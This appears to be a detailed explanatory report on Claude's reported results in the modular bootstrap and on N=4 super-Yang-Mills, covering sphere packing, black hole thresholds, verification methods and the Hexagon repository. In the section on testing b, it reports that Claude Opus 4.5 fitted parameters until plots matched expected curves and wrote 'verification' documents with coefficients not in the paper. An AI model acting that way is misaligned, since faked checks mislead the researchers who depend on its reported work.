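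The mathematicians Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found a way to bound the density from above without examining individual arrangements. Suppose that the centres of the spheres form a lattice, scaled so that there is one centre per unit of volume. By the Poisson summation formula, the sum of a suitable function f over the lattice equals the sum of its Fourier transform over a second, dual lattice. Cohn and Elkies used an f that equals its transform at the origin, is negative beyond a distance r, and has a transform that is never negative. If all the centres were more than r apart, the sum of f would be less than its value at the origin, while the sum of the transform would be at least that value. This would contradict the formula, so some centres must lie within r of each other, which limits the size of the spheres. Cohn and Elkies extended the argument to arrangements that are not lattices.

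This closely resembles the modular bootstrap. The lattice corresponds to the list of levels, the shortest distance to the lowest level, and f to the functional. The comparison becomes exact if we write a level as Δ = x²/2, where x is a distance. Its weight e^(−2πβΔ) is then e^(−πβx²), a bell curve. The Fourier transform of a bell curve in d dimensions is another bell curve, with β replaced by 1/β and an extra factor of β^(−d/2). Exchanging the circles of the torus therefore amounts to a Fourier transform, and the extra factor determines d.

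For CFTs with c additional conserved currents in each direction around the circle, like the theories of c free fields mentioned earlier, d is 2c. Hartman and colleagues showed that for these theories the spinless bootstrap yields the same limit as the Cohn–Elkies method in 2c dimensions. For packings that are not lattices, this equivalence relies on a conjecture about f, which holds for every functional constructed so far. If Δ_U is the bootstrap limit, the fraction of space that spheres can fill is at most

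(π^c/c!)(Δ_U/2)^c.

The two exact cases, c = 4 and c = 12, correspond to 8 and 24 dimensions. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska solved the packing problem in eight dimensions by finding the right f, and she and four colleagues solved it in 24 dimensions soon afterwards. The functional from physics gives exactly the part of each f that changes sign under a Fourier transform. With Δ_U = 1, the formula for eight dimensions gives π⁴/384, so the spheres fill about 25 per cent of the space. In 24 dimensions, the best packing is the Leech lattice, in which each sphere touches 196,560 others, which is also the number of primaries at Δ = 2 in the bootstrap.

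Ordinary three-dimensional gravity has no such additional currents. Its levels satisfy Δ = x²/2 + (c − 1)/12, and the extra factor corresponds to d = 2, whatever the value of c. The vacuum, with Δ = 0, would then have a negative x², so x could not be a real distance. Theorems about packings therefore do not apply to ordinary gravity, although the functionals can still be used. For example, a packing bound of Kabatiansky and Levenshtein gives about c/9.8 for theories with the additional currents, which is better than the c/8.856 from the combined functionals, but it does not improve the limit of c/8.503 for ordinary gravity.

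### Why the exact limit stayed out of reach

The computer searches could come very close to the best limit at a given c, but not at infinite c. At c = 1,800, the logarithmic term in the best fit still contributes about 3.3 to the limit, and leaving it out changes the estimated slope from 1/9.08 to 1/9.04 or 1/9.01. A formula that fits well up to 1,800 may omit a term that matters only at much larger c. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out a stronger limit.

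Finding the exact limit requires a functional that proves it and a list of levels that reaches it. Physicists had both for c = 4 and c = 12. At c = 12 the list has 196,882 primaries at Δ = 2 and 21,099,994 at Δ = 3, and its sum over states is the j-function from number theory minus 744. The list does not have to belong to a real theory to prove that the spinless method can do no better. No CFT with c = 12 has these levels, because computer searches that include spin show that the lowest level must be strictly below 2.

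For large c, nobody had either the functional or the list. The two functionals that gave c/8.503 belong to an infinite family, and the best functional could be a combination of the whole family. Adding more members gives more freedom, but the combination must still be positive for every level above the limit.

In the computed lists, the high levels approach the evenly spaced values c/8 + 1/2 + n, where n is a whole number, and the deviations seem to shrink exponentially as √n grows. But the slope depends on the low levels, where the deviations are large. Hartman and colleagues suggested an expansion in which n grows in proportion to c, which might cover them, but left it for future work.

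In October 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Claude's exact result, Perlmutter still gave about c/8.5 as the best proven limit and c/9.1 as the best extrapolation. The slope of the spinless bound could therefore have been anything from 1/12 to 1/8.503.

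## The exact limit Claude found

Claude's second result is the exact value of the spinless bound. The opening summary of Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026), does not give this value, so it does not show whether the extrapolated value of about c/9.1 is correct. The proof is in a preprint on Hexagon, an online repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science.

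Press reports described the result more broadly than Anthropic did. Parolari (2026), in *Claude resuelve dos problemas de agujeros negros con IA*, writes of an exact limit for the modular bootstrap, and Elia writes of a mathematical limit of quantum gravity. Anthropic credits Claude only with the limit of the simplest version of the bootstrap, which ignores spin. The difference matters because other versions use more information and may exclude more, and the lightest object in every real theory may be well below anything the spinless method can prove.

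### The two halves of an exact limit

Showing that a limit is exact takes both a functional that proves the limit and a list of levels that satisfies the exchange symmetry and starts exactly at the limit. Because such a list exists, no functional can prove a stronger limit.

The case c = 4 shows how the halves meet. With q = e^(−2πβ), consider the sum over states

Z(β) = e^(2πβ/3)(1 + 248q + 4,124q² + 34,752q³ + …),

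which is the cube root of the j-function. It has one vacuum, 248 states at Δ = 1, 4,124 at Δ = 2 and so on. At β = 2, where the system is cold, the vacuum contributes 65.94 and the 248 states add 0.06, for a total of 66. At β = 1/2 the system is hot and the vacuum contributes only 2.85. The next three levels contribute 30.54, 21.95 and 7.99, all the higher ones together 2.67, and the total is again 66.

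The first level of this list is 1, so the spinless bound at c = 4 can't be less than 1. The functional that Hartman and colleagues took from the four-point problem shows that the bound can't be more than 1 either. This list, unlike the one at c = 12, belongs to a real theory of eight massless fermion fields.

The best functional is never negative at any level in the list, and its total over the list is zero, so it must be zero at each level. At c = 4, it is zero at every positive whole number Δ. The right list of levels therefore gives the functional's zeros, and vice versa.

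### How far simple lists go

Some lists for large c are easy to write down. At c = 24, one can square the sum over states for c = 12, the j-function minus 744, and subtract 393,766. The result is

q^(−2) + 2 + 42,987,520q + …

The first term is the vacuum, and the 2 is the number of its ripples at Δ = 2. The first real objects appear at Δ = 3, so the spinless bound at c = 24 is at least 3. The four-point functional shows that the bound is at most c/8 + 1/2, which is 3.5 at c = 24.

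The same construction works whenever c is a multiple of 12, and its first level is always c/12 + 1. For these values of c, no list made only of whole-number levels can have a higher first level. The sum over states for such a list must be a polynomial of degree c/12 in the j-function, which has c/12 + 1 free coefficients. The vacuum and its ripples fix all of these coefficients, and the first level left over is c/12 + 1.

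At c = 1,200 this gives a first level of 101, while black holes begin at 100. The spinless method therefore cannot prove that every universe of this kind contains something as light as the lightest black hole. This follows from the list alone, whatever the exact limit is. A list with a first level much higher than 101 needs levels at fractional values of Δ. The best limit from the computer searches at c = 1,200 is about 134, which suggests that such lists exist.

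### Why light black holes are hard to detect

The entropy of a black hole helps explain this distance between 100 and 134. In three dimensions, the formula A/4 gives a black hole of horizon radius r an entropy of πcr/(3L). Its energy reduces its statistical weight, and at β = 1, where the Hawking–Page transition occurs, the reduction is a factor of e^(−πcr²/(6L²)). Empty AdS space has a weight of e^(πc/6) at the same temperature. Dividing one by the other gives the contribution of black holes of that size relative to empty space:

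exp[−(πc/6)(1 − r/L)²].

Black holes with r = L, which have Δ = c/6, contribute as much as empty space. Smaller black holes contribute exponentially less, and their share of the sum is even lower at any other temperature. The table gives the numbers for c = 1,200 and shows what each limit on the lowest level would mean for a black hole of that mass.

| Limit on the lowest level | Value at c = 1,200 | Horizon radius r/L | Contribution relative to empty space at β = 1 |
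|---|---|---|---|
| c/6 + 0.474 (Hellerman) | 200.5 | 1.00 | about 1 |
| c/8.503 (Hartman and colleagues, leading term) | 141.1 | 0.64 | 10⁻³⁵ |
| c/9.08 + 0.439 ln c − 0.896 (Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues, fitted) | 134.4 | 0.59 | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| c/9.1 (the same fit, rounded and without its small terms) | 131.9 | 0.56 | 10⁻⁵² |
| c/12 + 1 (list built from the j-function) | 101 | 0.10 | 10⁻²²¹ |
| c/12 (lightest black hole) | 100 | 0 | 10⁻²⁷³ |

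Hellerman's two derivatives reach almost exactly the point where black holes start to dominate the sum. To get below it, a functional has to detect contributions that are almost absent at every temperature. This is possible only because the exchange symmetry must hold exactly, so even a difference of one part in 10⁴⁷ matters. That is probably one reason the searches at large c needed thousands of derivatives.

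The exchange symmetry also shows how little the sum over states depends on light black holes. Suppose c is 1,200 and the first level is at 134.4, so the black holes between 100 and 134.4 are missing. At β = 1.1, a temperature about nine per cent below the transition, all the levels above the vacuum together contribute less than one part in 10¹⁷ of the sum. The symmetry then fixes the sum at the corresponding temperature above the transition to the same accuracy. A universe without its lightest black holes would therefore have almost exactly the same free energy as one with them, and would go through the same abrupt transition.

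### What can still improve the limit

Using more derivatives in the spinless method brings the computed value closer to the exact limit but never below it. Getting closer to c/12 therefore requires adding more information about the theory.

The most obvious addition is spin. Twisting the torus lets a functional distinguish levels that have the same Δ but different spins, such as 0 and 2, and the functional then needs to be positive only for combinations of energy and spin that can occur in a theory. The searches at c = 12 got below 2 this way, but it is uncertain how much spin helps at large c. In the searches so far, requiring whole-number spins helped less as c grew. However, those searches went only to a derivative order of about 175, compared with thousands in the spinless searches at large c, and may have stopped too early to show the effect of spin there.

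One could also require each level to occur a whole number of times, since no theory can contain half a state. The bootstrap normally allows any positive number, so half of one valid list added to half of another is also valid. *Improving Modular Bootstrap Bounds with Integrality* (2023) shows that the whole-number requirement lowers the limit when c is small. For theories with c = 3 and three additional conserved currents in each direction, the limit drops to 3/4 under a mild further assumption, which matches the first level of a known theory. The requirement also slightly lowers the limit for ordinary theories with c just above 1.

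At large c, requiring a whole number of states at every level can't by itself bring a spinless limit down to the black hole threshold. The lists built from the j-function already meet this requirement, so the limit stays at or above c/12 + 1 whenever c is a multiple of 12. The requirement might still rule out lists with a much higher first level, such as those near 134 at c = 1,200. Physicists have argued that its effect is negligible at large c, but nobody had tested this directly when they made the argument.

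### Consequences for sphere packing

The exact limit for ordinary gravity does not change the sphere-packing bounds, because the link with sphere packing is exact only for theories with the additional conserved currents. *Bootstrapping Euclidean Lattices* (2026) also describes this link. Anthropic's summary describes the result as one about candidate theories of quantum gravity and mentions no change to any packing bound.

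An exact limit for theories with the additional currents would have direct consequences in high dimensions. If their lowest level is at most c/s, the density formula from the previous section becomes roughly

(πe/(2s))^(d/2), with d = 2c.

The best proven value, s ≈ 9.8, means that spheres in d dimensions fill at most about 2^(−0.599d) of the space when d is large. The typical theory of free fields, whose lowest level is about c/17, corresponds to a packing with density 2^(−d). The densest packings that mathematicians have proved to exist in high dimensions improve on that only by factors that grow much more slowly than 2^d. In 100 dimensions, 2^(−0.599d) and 2^(−d) differ by a factor of about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion. Knowing the exact limit of the Cohn–Elkies method would show how much of this difference it could ever remove.

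Packing theory also shows what added conditions can do. Salmon (2026), in *Linear Programming Bounds for Fibered Sphere Packings*, adapts the Cohn–Elkies method to packings made of shifted copies of one fixed lattice of lower dimension. When the fixed lattice is E₈, the densest in eight dimensions, the method gives an exact answer in 16 dimensions, where no packing of this kind is denser than the highly symmetric Barnes–Wall lattice. When the fixed lattice is A₃, the arrangement grocers use to stack oranges, Salmon proves that even the method's best limit is too weak to prove a conjecture of Cohn and Rajagopal. The conjecture may still be true, but proving it will take more than this method.

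## How the agents worked and how the answers were checked

According to Reed, Claude worked on the 2003 problem by running a small research group of copies of itself. The group worked out almost every piece of the calculation independently and compared its mathematics with known results. Each copy is an agent, an instance of the model that can write and run programs, keep notes in files and act on what it finds. Neither Reed nor EconoTimes gives the number of copies, the running time or the cost.

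Several agents can work on a calculation of this kind at once, because its thousands of terms belong to separate families of diagrams that can be computed independently and then summed. The agents have to agree on conventions beforehand, such as how to normalise the colour matrices and where to put the minus signs for fermions. If they used different conventions, the sum would be wrong even if each agent's result were correct.

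Earlier projects with Claude ranged from constant human supervision to almost none. In *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how he guided an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, through a calculation in the theory of quarks and gluons using only text prompts. Three language models drew up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved a summary of each finished task to a file so it could look up the results later. The first pass took about two and a half hours. Getting the paper right took two weeks, 110 drafts and 36 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Schwartz estimates that such a paper usually takes a year.

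*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, refutes a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

### The nine-loop calculation of September 2026

The closest precedent in physics is another calculation in N=4 super-Yang-Mills. On 7 August 2026, Matt von Hippel, a former theorist who now writes about science, listed some long-standing problems in his old field on his blog and said he would take notice if AI solved any of them. Anthropic staff read the post and chose one. By 25 September, von Hippel had described Claude's solution in a guest post for the company.

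He had wanted a problem whose difficulty he could judge in advance. When a problem needs a new idea, he argues, nobody knows how hard the idea is to find until someone has found it. For this problem, researchers knew in principle what to do, and the obstacle seemed to be the amount of computing required.

The task was to find a scattering amplitude to nine loops, meaning up to the term of order λ⁹. The amplitude gives the probability that particles collide and fly apart in a particular way. Theorists reach nine loops with another kind of bootstrap, which starts from conditions that the answer has to satisfy, rather than by adding up diagrams, so the fact that b needs only three loops does not make it easier to calculate. At nine loops the answer is a combination of functions built from eighteen nested integrations. Theorists write down the most general combination with unknown coefficients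 and then impose the conditions, such as the right behaviour when two particles fly off in parallel. Each condition gives linear equations for the coefficients. The method is well established, but the number of unknowns grows quickly with each loop.

Von Hippel had expected the calculation to require either a new technique or a great deal of computing power. Claude used the known method, and the whole project cost about $1,000. In his companion blog post, *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), he adds that at least 90 per cent of the computing cost went to running the language model and the rest to the calculation itself. A person who wrote the programs by hand would have needed roughly a tenth of the computing power. For comparison, he cites a cost of $15 million for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

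Anthropic contacted Lance Dixon, a physicist who helped develop the bootstrap for amplitudes, only after Claude had finished. This surprised von Hippel, because AI companies had mostly spoken to an academic before trying to solve a problem. He has asked Anthropic to approach the scientists first if it takes on any other problems on his list.

A group outside Anthropic obtained most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI, which is some evidence for it. Anthropic used a publicly available model, so other scientists can try similar problems and will soon notice if the company exaggerated.

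Von Hippel examined Anthropic's account of the work, not the calculation itself. He did not see the model's logs, but staff could look up details on the spot when he asked, and their descriptions matched what he expected of such systems. Anthropic paid him for his time, at about the middle of his usual range for journalism. He signed nothing with the company, not even a confidentiality agreement, and writes on 4gravitons that Anthropic's edits did not change his message.

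Physicists had already worked out the method for calculating b, as they had for the nine-loop result. But Claude did both calculations of b, whereas a rival group also had most of the nine-loop result.

### Testing the value of b

Physicists judge a number like −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ² by the tests that the calculation passes along the way, because nobody can tell whether it is correct just by looking at it.

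One test is to vary the cutoff. If every sum stops at j = J, a diagram that diverges as a ln J changes by 0.69a each time J doubles. These changes must cancel in the total, which must converge to a single value as J increases.

N=4 super-Yang-Mills also allows a test that the gluon theory did not, because integrability gives its Hagedorn temperature exactly. The diagrams that determine b also determine m₁², the coefficient that vanishes at that temperature. At order λ, the Hagedorn temperature rises by the fraction λ/(8π²). Since m₁² falls by about 10.4R per unit of temperature, the two-loop diagrams must give

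m₁² ≈ 0.050 λ

at the Hagedorn temperature of the free theory. This test also reveals which convention for λ a calculation uses. A result of 0.025λ or 0.100λ would mean that its λ differs by a factor of 2 from the one used here, and that one has to rescale b accordingly.

The test becomes much stricter at order λ², where the three-loop diagrams contribute to both m₁² and the quartic term A. All four closed colour lines carry a U or a U† in the contributions to A, but only two do in those to m₁². A missing diagram or a wrong fermion sign would therefore normally also make the second correction to the Hagedorn temperature wrong, and that correction can be checked against the value from Harmark and Wilhelm's equations. This comparison tests the detailed patterns of fermions and scalars, which neither the gluon theory nor the plane-wave matrix model can test.

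Individual states provide a test at low temperature. From the six spinless fields one can form 21 traces of two letters, such as tr(Φ₁Φ₂). At λ = 0 they all have energy 2/R and together contribute 21x² to the sum over states. Supersymmetry keeps twenty of these energies fixed. The remaining state is the sum of the six squares, and its energy is

(2 + 3λ/(4π²) − 3λ²/(16π⁴) + …)/R.

After the average over U, the diagrams must therefore turn 21x² into 20x² plus x raised to the power 2 + 0.076λ − 0.0019λ².

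Supersymmetry also allows a direct test of the fermion signs. If fermionic states count negatively and charge and rotation receive suitable extra weights, the states whose energies depend on λ cancel in pairs. The sum over states is then the same at every λ, so all the corrections from the diagrams must add up to zero. This test takes more work because the extra weights separate states that otherwise contribute equally.

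These tests use the same diagrams as b but select different terms from them, so the most direct check is a second calculation of b itself. Claude did this by a different method, and EconoTimes reports that the physicist, whom it does not name, also compared Claude's result with known cases.

Schwartz's project shows why it helps to have a person check the known cases. Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted parameters until its plots matched the expected curves, and it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. A model can match a known result without calculating it correctly. Schwartz found such errors by going through every step and asking Claude to run the field's standard tests. These included checking that the answer stays the same when an arbitrary energy scale changes, and that it agrees with established results when expanded in powers of the coupling. Each test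 exposed mistakes and took Claude about five minutes.

The worst error in that project was in an early formula on which everything else depended. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system and could not find the mistake by itself because it assumed the formula was correct. Even Schwartz needed hours to find it. He also had models from OpenAI and Google check the details. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but in a few places all three missed terms. If Claude had repeated the calculation of b by the same method, it could have reused a wrong formula from the first run.

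### Checking an exact limit

The modular bootstrap result is a mathematical proof, and a reader can check it without repeating the search that led to it. The check has two parts, one for the functional and one for the list of levels.

The functional's value f(Δ) must not be negative for any Δ above the limit, and checking a sample of values cannot prove this. In the computer searches, f is a polynomial times a positive factor. Sturm's method, published in 1829, uses exact arithmetic to count a polynomial's zeros above any given point. If the polynomial has no zeros above the limit and f is positive at one point there, f is positive everywhere above the limit.

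An exact limit usually requires a functional that is not a polynomial, so its sign has to be proved in another way. For example, Viazovska's function for sphere packing in eight dimensions, written in terms of the levels Δ, is the product of sin²(πΔ) and an integral. The first factor is never negative, and it is zero at every whole number Δ, where the list for c = 4 has its levels. Viazovska determined the sign of the integral by showing that the integrand has the same sign everywhere.

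The argument also requires that applying the functional to each level separately and adding up the results gives the same answer as applying it to the whole sum over states. This always holds when the functional is built from finitely many derivatives, but it can fail with infinitely many, so the proof has to address it.

To check the list, the reader confirms that the vacuum appears exactly once, that no level occurs a negative number of times and that the sum over states has the exchange symmetry. Comparing the sum at β and 1/β for a few values quickly exposes a wrong list. Proving the symmetry requires an identity that holds for every β, such as those from number theory for the j-function.

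Earlier results also restrict what the exact limit can be, whatever method someone uses to find it:

| Central charge | Lowest possible value of the limit | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1,800 | 151 | 201.0 |
| c → ∞ | c/12 | c/8.503 |

A formula that fell outside this table would be wrong, and a reader could see that before studying its proof.

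Proofs like this are also suitable for a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step. Anthropic's researchers used one, Lean 4, for *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The calculation of b is less suitable. A proof checker could confirm the value of each sum, but someone would first have to show that these are the right sums for N=4 super-Yang-Mills, which is much of the difficulty.

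### Hexagon and its labels

Anthropic posted both papers on Hexagon, a repository still in beta, where they have consecutive numbers in the November series. Hexagon accepts papers in mathematics, theoretical computer science and a few related fields, including mathematical physics and quantum physics. It has no category for particle theory or gravity, the fields of most experts on these two problems.

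Software screens every submission to Hexagon, and during the beta phase a human moderator also reviews it before it appears. Hexagon does not carry out peer review, and it states that acceptance is not a judgement of correctness, quality or novelty. The assurance that the results are right therefore comes from the checks described above.

Hexagon's entries carry two labels that ordinary preprints lack. The first gives the origin of the text, for example "Primarily human-written text" or "Primarily AI-generated text". The second shows how much humans understand: "all parts", "some parts" or "no parts". Contributors can add a provenance statement explaining who did what. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "some parts", and the date and token count for the core algorithm come from its provenance statement.

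A reader can confirm some of the results without anyone having understood the argument. One example is a 37-page paper on entropy inequalities in holographic duality, contributed by Antti Hippeläinen and listed in Hexagon's *Quantum Physics*. It is labelled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "no parts", but several of its main results, which state that a certain kind of proof does not exist, rest on certificates that a computer can check line by line.

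The labels can also describe an AI system's contribution without making it an author. Schwartz had wanted to name Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server arXiv does not allow this, because a language model cannot take responsibility for a paper. He instead listed Claude's work in the acknowledgments and took full responsibility for the paper. For the 3-SAT paper, Hexagon lists Anthropic as the contributor, and the provenance statement credits Claude with the discovery.

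## Where the results fit in quantum gravity research

Claude found that b is negative, which means the transition is first-order at both ends of the coupling range. In 2003 Aharony and colleagues suggested that the transition at small λ might be continuously connected to the Hawking–Page transition. The new result supports the simplest form of that idea, a single line of first-order transitions from weak to strong coupling.

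### Between weak and strong coupling

Small corrections at each end show which way the line sets out. At small λ, interactions raise the transition temperature by the fraction λ/(8π²). At large λ, the finite length of strings adds new terms to Einstein's equations. The first of them contains four powers of the curvature, and its relative size is λ^(−3/2). Evaluated outside a black hole with r = L, it lowers the free energy by about 9.0N²/(λ^(3/2)L). The black hole therefore beats the gas at a slightly lower temperature,

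T = (3/(2πL))(1 − 6.0/λ^(3/2)).

A colder black hole is also smaller, so the entropy jump and the latent heat fall too.

| Quantity at the transition | Value as λ → 0 | Value as λ → ∞ | First correction at large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.380/L | 0.477/L | lower by the fraction 6.0/λ^(3/2) |
| Entropy jump | 0.988N² | 3.14N² | lower by the fraction 54/λ^(3/2) |
| Latent heat | 0.375N²/L | 1.5N²/L | lower by the fraction 60/λ^(3/2) |

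All three corrections shift the results towards the weak-coupling values. At λ = 100, the corrections lower the latent heat by 6 per cent and the temperature by 0.6 per cent. Below about λ = 20, the correction to the latent heat is comparable to the latent heat itself, so the formulas are no longer reliable.

The Hagedorn temperature T_H narrows the uncertain range further, because an abrupt transition has to occur below T_H. The first two terms in the formula for T_H are 0.11λ^(1/4)/L and 1/(2πL), or 0.159/L. With the first term alone, T_H equals the transition temperature at λ of about 300. Adding the second raises T_H there to about 0.63/L, well above the transition. At λ = 100, T_H is about 0.51/L and the transition is at 0.475/L, so the black hole still becomes thermodynamically favored while the gas is stable, as a first-order transition requires. If the transition changes order at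 all, it probably does so between λ of order 1 and λ of several tens.

In that range, the transition could become continuous and later abrupt again. The quartic term would vanish at both changes, and higher powers of u₁ would determine the outcome there. Or the transition could stay abrupt but split into two steps, with a third phase between glueballs and plasma. No known theorem excludes either possibility, though nothing at the two ends suggests either one.

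Even if the order of the transition stays the same from small λ to large λ, the symmetry of some unstable states must change. At small λ, the unstable states keep the symmetry among the six spinless fields of the gauge theory. At large λ, a black hole with a radius below about 0.44L breaks this symmetry, because it gathers at one place on the five-dimensional sphere that forms the rest of the spacetime instead of spreading evenly over it. This does not affect the order of the transition at fixed temperature, because the small black hole at the Hawking–Page temperature has a radius of 0.5L and is still evenly spread. At fixed energy, however, the sequence of states would differ between small and large λ.

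### What further calculations could show

A four-loop calculation would give the next term in b and a first estimate of how far the weak-coupling result extends. Terms with |u₁|⁶ need six traces and first appear at order λ⁴. At infinite N, the expansions in λ of many states' energies converge only up to λ = π² ≈ 9.9. If the series for b behaves the same way, adding loops will not extend the result beyond that point without extrapolation.

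Integrability works at every λ, but only for the confined phase. Ekhammar, Minahan and Thull have extended it to gases in which states with charge or rotation have extra statistical weight. They calculated the Hagedorn temperature at zero coupling by counting states and at strong coupling from string theory, then solved the exact equations numerically for couplings in between. For one charge, the numerical results agreed with the string prediction up to terms of order λ^(−1/4). This gives an upper limit on the temperature of an abrupt transition for each value of the extra weight. To use these limits, theorists would also need the free energy of the plasma at the same λ.

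A computer simulation of the gauge theory would give that free energy directly. Supersymmetry makes this difficult, because two successive supersymmetry transformations amount to a small shift in space or time, and a lattice of points allows only shifts by whole steps. The simulations in *Holography on the lattice* (2025) preserve part of the supersymmetry in a three-dimensional relative of N=4 super-Yang-Mills. They use eight colours and up to 32 lattice points in each direction of space, and cover a transition whose gravitational counterpart is a uniform black object gathering in one place.

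The four-dimensional theory on a sphere is harder to simulate, since a sphere has no regular lattice with many points. Ishii, Ishiki, Shimasaki and Tsuchiya proposed getting around this in 2008 by obtaining the theory from the plane-wave matrix model. A simulation would at least be easier at intermediate coupling than at weak coupling. With eight colours, the barrier at the Hawking–Page transition is about 6 high in S at intermediate coupling, enough to produce visible hysteresis, but it would be about 0.00001 at λ = 0.1.

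Simulations can mislead even in a simpler model. *Thermal phase transition in Yang-Mills matrix model* (2019) studies matrices that depend only on time and arise from a two-dimensional gauge theory at high temperature. Earlier work had found two continuous transitions, of second and third order, while later work had found a single abrupt, first-order one. The 2019 simulations used larger matrices and finer time steps, and also found a first-order transition. The simulations that showed two transitions had probably used matrices too small to approximate the limit of infinite matrix size, so a result for N=4 super-Yang-Mills with eight colours would need the same caution.

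### Evidence about black holes made of strings

Elia overstates Claude's result by writing that it strengthens the holographic duality at two extremes. Testing a duality requires calculating the same quantity on both sides at the same λ and comparing the answers. At small λ only the gauge theory calculation exists, and at large λ the order of the transition comes from gravity alone. A positive b would not have refuted the duality either, because the order could have changed at some λ in between.

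A proper test uses a quantity that does not depend on λ, such as the weighted sum over states in which fermionic states count negatively. Since 2018 theorists have used such sums to count the states of certain supersymmetric black holes in five-dimensional AdS, reproducing A/4. But gravity and gauge theory appeared to disagree about where the transition occurs, which led to speculation about missing solutions of Einstein's equations. Part of the explanation may be that the weights are complex numbers, so contributions can cancel and delay deconfinement.

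If the duality holds, Claude's result also describes strings in a regime that string theorists cannot yet study directly. In 1996 Gary Horowitz and Joseph Polchinski argued that a black hole that shrinks to about the length of a string turns into a tangle of strings with the same entropy, up to a numerical factor. The plasma at small λ fits this picture, since its entropy at the transition is about a third of the large black hole's and both are proportional to N². The negative b means that a barrier separates the tangle from the competing gas phase, as it does for a black hole. So the abruptness of the transition does not depend on a horizon or on a smooth geometry around it.

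### Does pure three-dimensional gravity exist?

The second result is part of the search for pure gravity in three dimensions, a theory without matter whose lightest objects are black holes at the threshold (c − 1)/12. In 2007 Edward Witten proposed candidate theories for values of c that are multiples of 24. The one at c = 24 exists, and its symmetry group is the Monster, the largest of the exceptional finite symmetry groups. Nobody has constructed the others.

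The same year, Alexander Maloney and Witten tried to calculate the sum over states directly from gravity. Every smooth solution of Einstein's equations with a torus as its boundary is a filled-in doughnut. In hot AdS space the circle of space shrinks to a point inside, and in the black hole the circle of time does. In infinitely many other solutions, the circle that shrinks winds several times around space and several times around time. Maloney and Witten added up all these solutions, including the quantum corrections from the boundary ripples. The total has the full symmetry of the torus by construction, so it satisfies the modular bootstrap's main condition.

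The resulting list of levels is nevertheless wrong in three ways. The levels form a continuous band, though a quantum theory on a circle should have discrete levels. At the threshold (c − 1)/12, the sum contains a level that occurs −6 times. For odd spins, the number of levels close to the threshold is negative, and it becomes more negative as the spin grows. Benjamin, Ooguri, Shao and Wang, who found this last fault in 2019, showed that an additional object could cancel it if its energy minus its spin is at most (c − 1)/16. This limit is three quarters of the black hole threshold, so the object would not be a black hole and the theory would no longer be pure gravity.

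Other repairs do not add matter. In 2020 Henry Maxfield and Gustavo Turiaci included further geometries that do not solve Einstein's equations. For odd spins, these geometries slightly shift the lowest black hole energy and make the number of energy levels positive again. The levels still form a continuous band, which suggests to many theorists that the gravity calculation gives an average over many boundary theories. If so, a definite theory of pure gravity may not exist, even though the averaged calculation makes sense.

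The exact spinless bound cannot settle this, because the spinless method can never exclude a first level at the threshold. The method also combines all the spins at a given energy, so a surplus at even spin can hide a negative number at odd spin.

### Stronger bootstrap conditions

In October 2026, Perlmutter proposed adding a condition to the bootstrap, based on the spacing of black hole energy levels. The levels of a chaotic quantum system repel one another and follow the statistics of large random matrices. In a range expected to contain a million levels, the actual number would typically be off by about a thousand if the levels were placed independently, but by only one or two if they followed random matrix statistics. Black holes show many signs of this regularity, and Perlmutter's condition requires a weak form of it.

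He starts with two theories that have the same central charge and the same light levels, and subtracts one sum over states from the other. The vacuum cancels, leaving only levels above the threshold. He then attaches an L-function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function, to this difference. The L-function can be written as a sum over the levels or as a product over its zeros, and equating the two forms connects the lowest level with the fluctuations of the high ones. If those fluctuations are as small as in random matrices, the lowest level can exceed (c − 1)/12 only by an amount that grows more slowly than c.

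That would bring the slope of the limit down to 1/12, the value physicists expected from black holes. But because the method compares two theories, it can show only that two different values of the spinless gap cannot both be high, so one exceptional value could remain at each large c. If exceptions of size c exist, all the other gaps must be even closer to the threshold, within order (ln c)². The condition excludes highly structured theories by assumption, so the new limit does not replace the spinless bound for CFTs in general.

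Another line of work requires every level to occur a whole number of times. *Constraining the spectral gap of 2d CFTs just above c=1* shows that this requirement gives the strongest limits when applied to levels with spin 1. When c is just above 1, a theory must resemble a single free field on a circle of some radius. If the circle is very large, the free field has two spin-1 levels at energy 1, then a wide gap in energy before the next. The bootstrap can then restrict the number of pairs of levels in a window to a range strictly between 3 and 4. No whole number lies in that range, so the theory cannot exist. Levels without spin have no such gap, and applying the requirement to them rules out much less.

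A theory must also give consistent answers when four operators interact, whichever pair is combined first. The sum over states alone does not contain this condition, called crossing symmetry. According to *The Virasoro Bootstrap* (2026), earlier modular searches with whole-number counts found no solutions for c between 1 and 1.06 with a first level between 0.3 and 0.5. Crossing symmetry excludes a larger region near c = 1, but only for theories whose lightest object has no spin and does not appear when two copies of it combine. The two conditions could complement each other, since the modular condition covers all the levels and crossing symmetry covers how they interact.

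Thaler, a particle physicist at MIT, and his collaborators turned the search into an optimisation problem and used machine learning to look for lists of levels that satisfy the torus symmetry. They found an apparent obstruction to theories with a small central charge and a high first level. Because a failed search is weaker than a proof, Thaler stresses robustness and reproducibility.

For theories of free fields, mathematicians can work directly with the underlying lattice. *Maximizing the spectral gap for free bosonic CFTs* (2026) proves the exact upper limit on the spectral gap at c = 3 for every such theory. Computer searches that included spin had reached only about 0.823 without extra assumptions. The proof relies on the geometry of the lattice's shortest vectors, which a list of energies does not include.

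All of these exact or nearly exact results concern small c, where space is not smooth. So far, only Perlmutter's condition addresses large c, where the theory would resemble gravity.

### Which approaches the results touch

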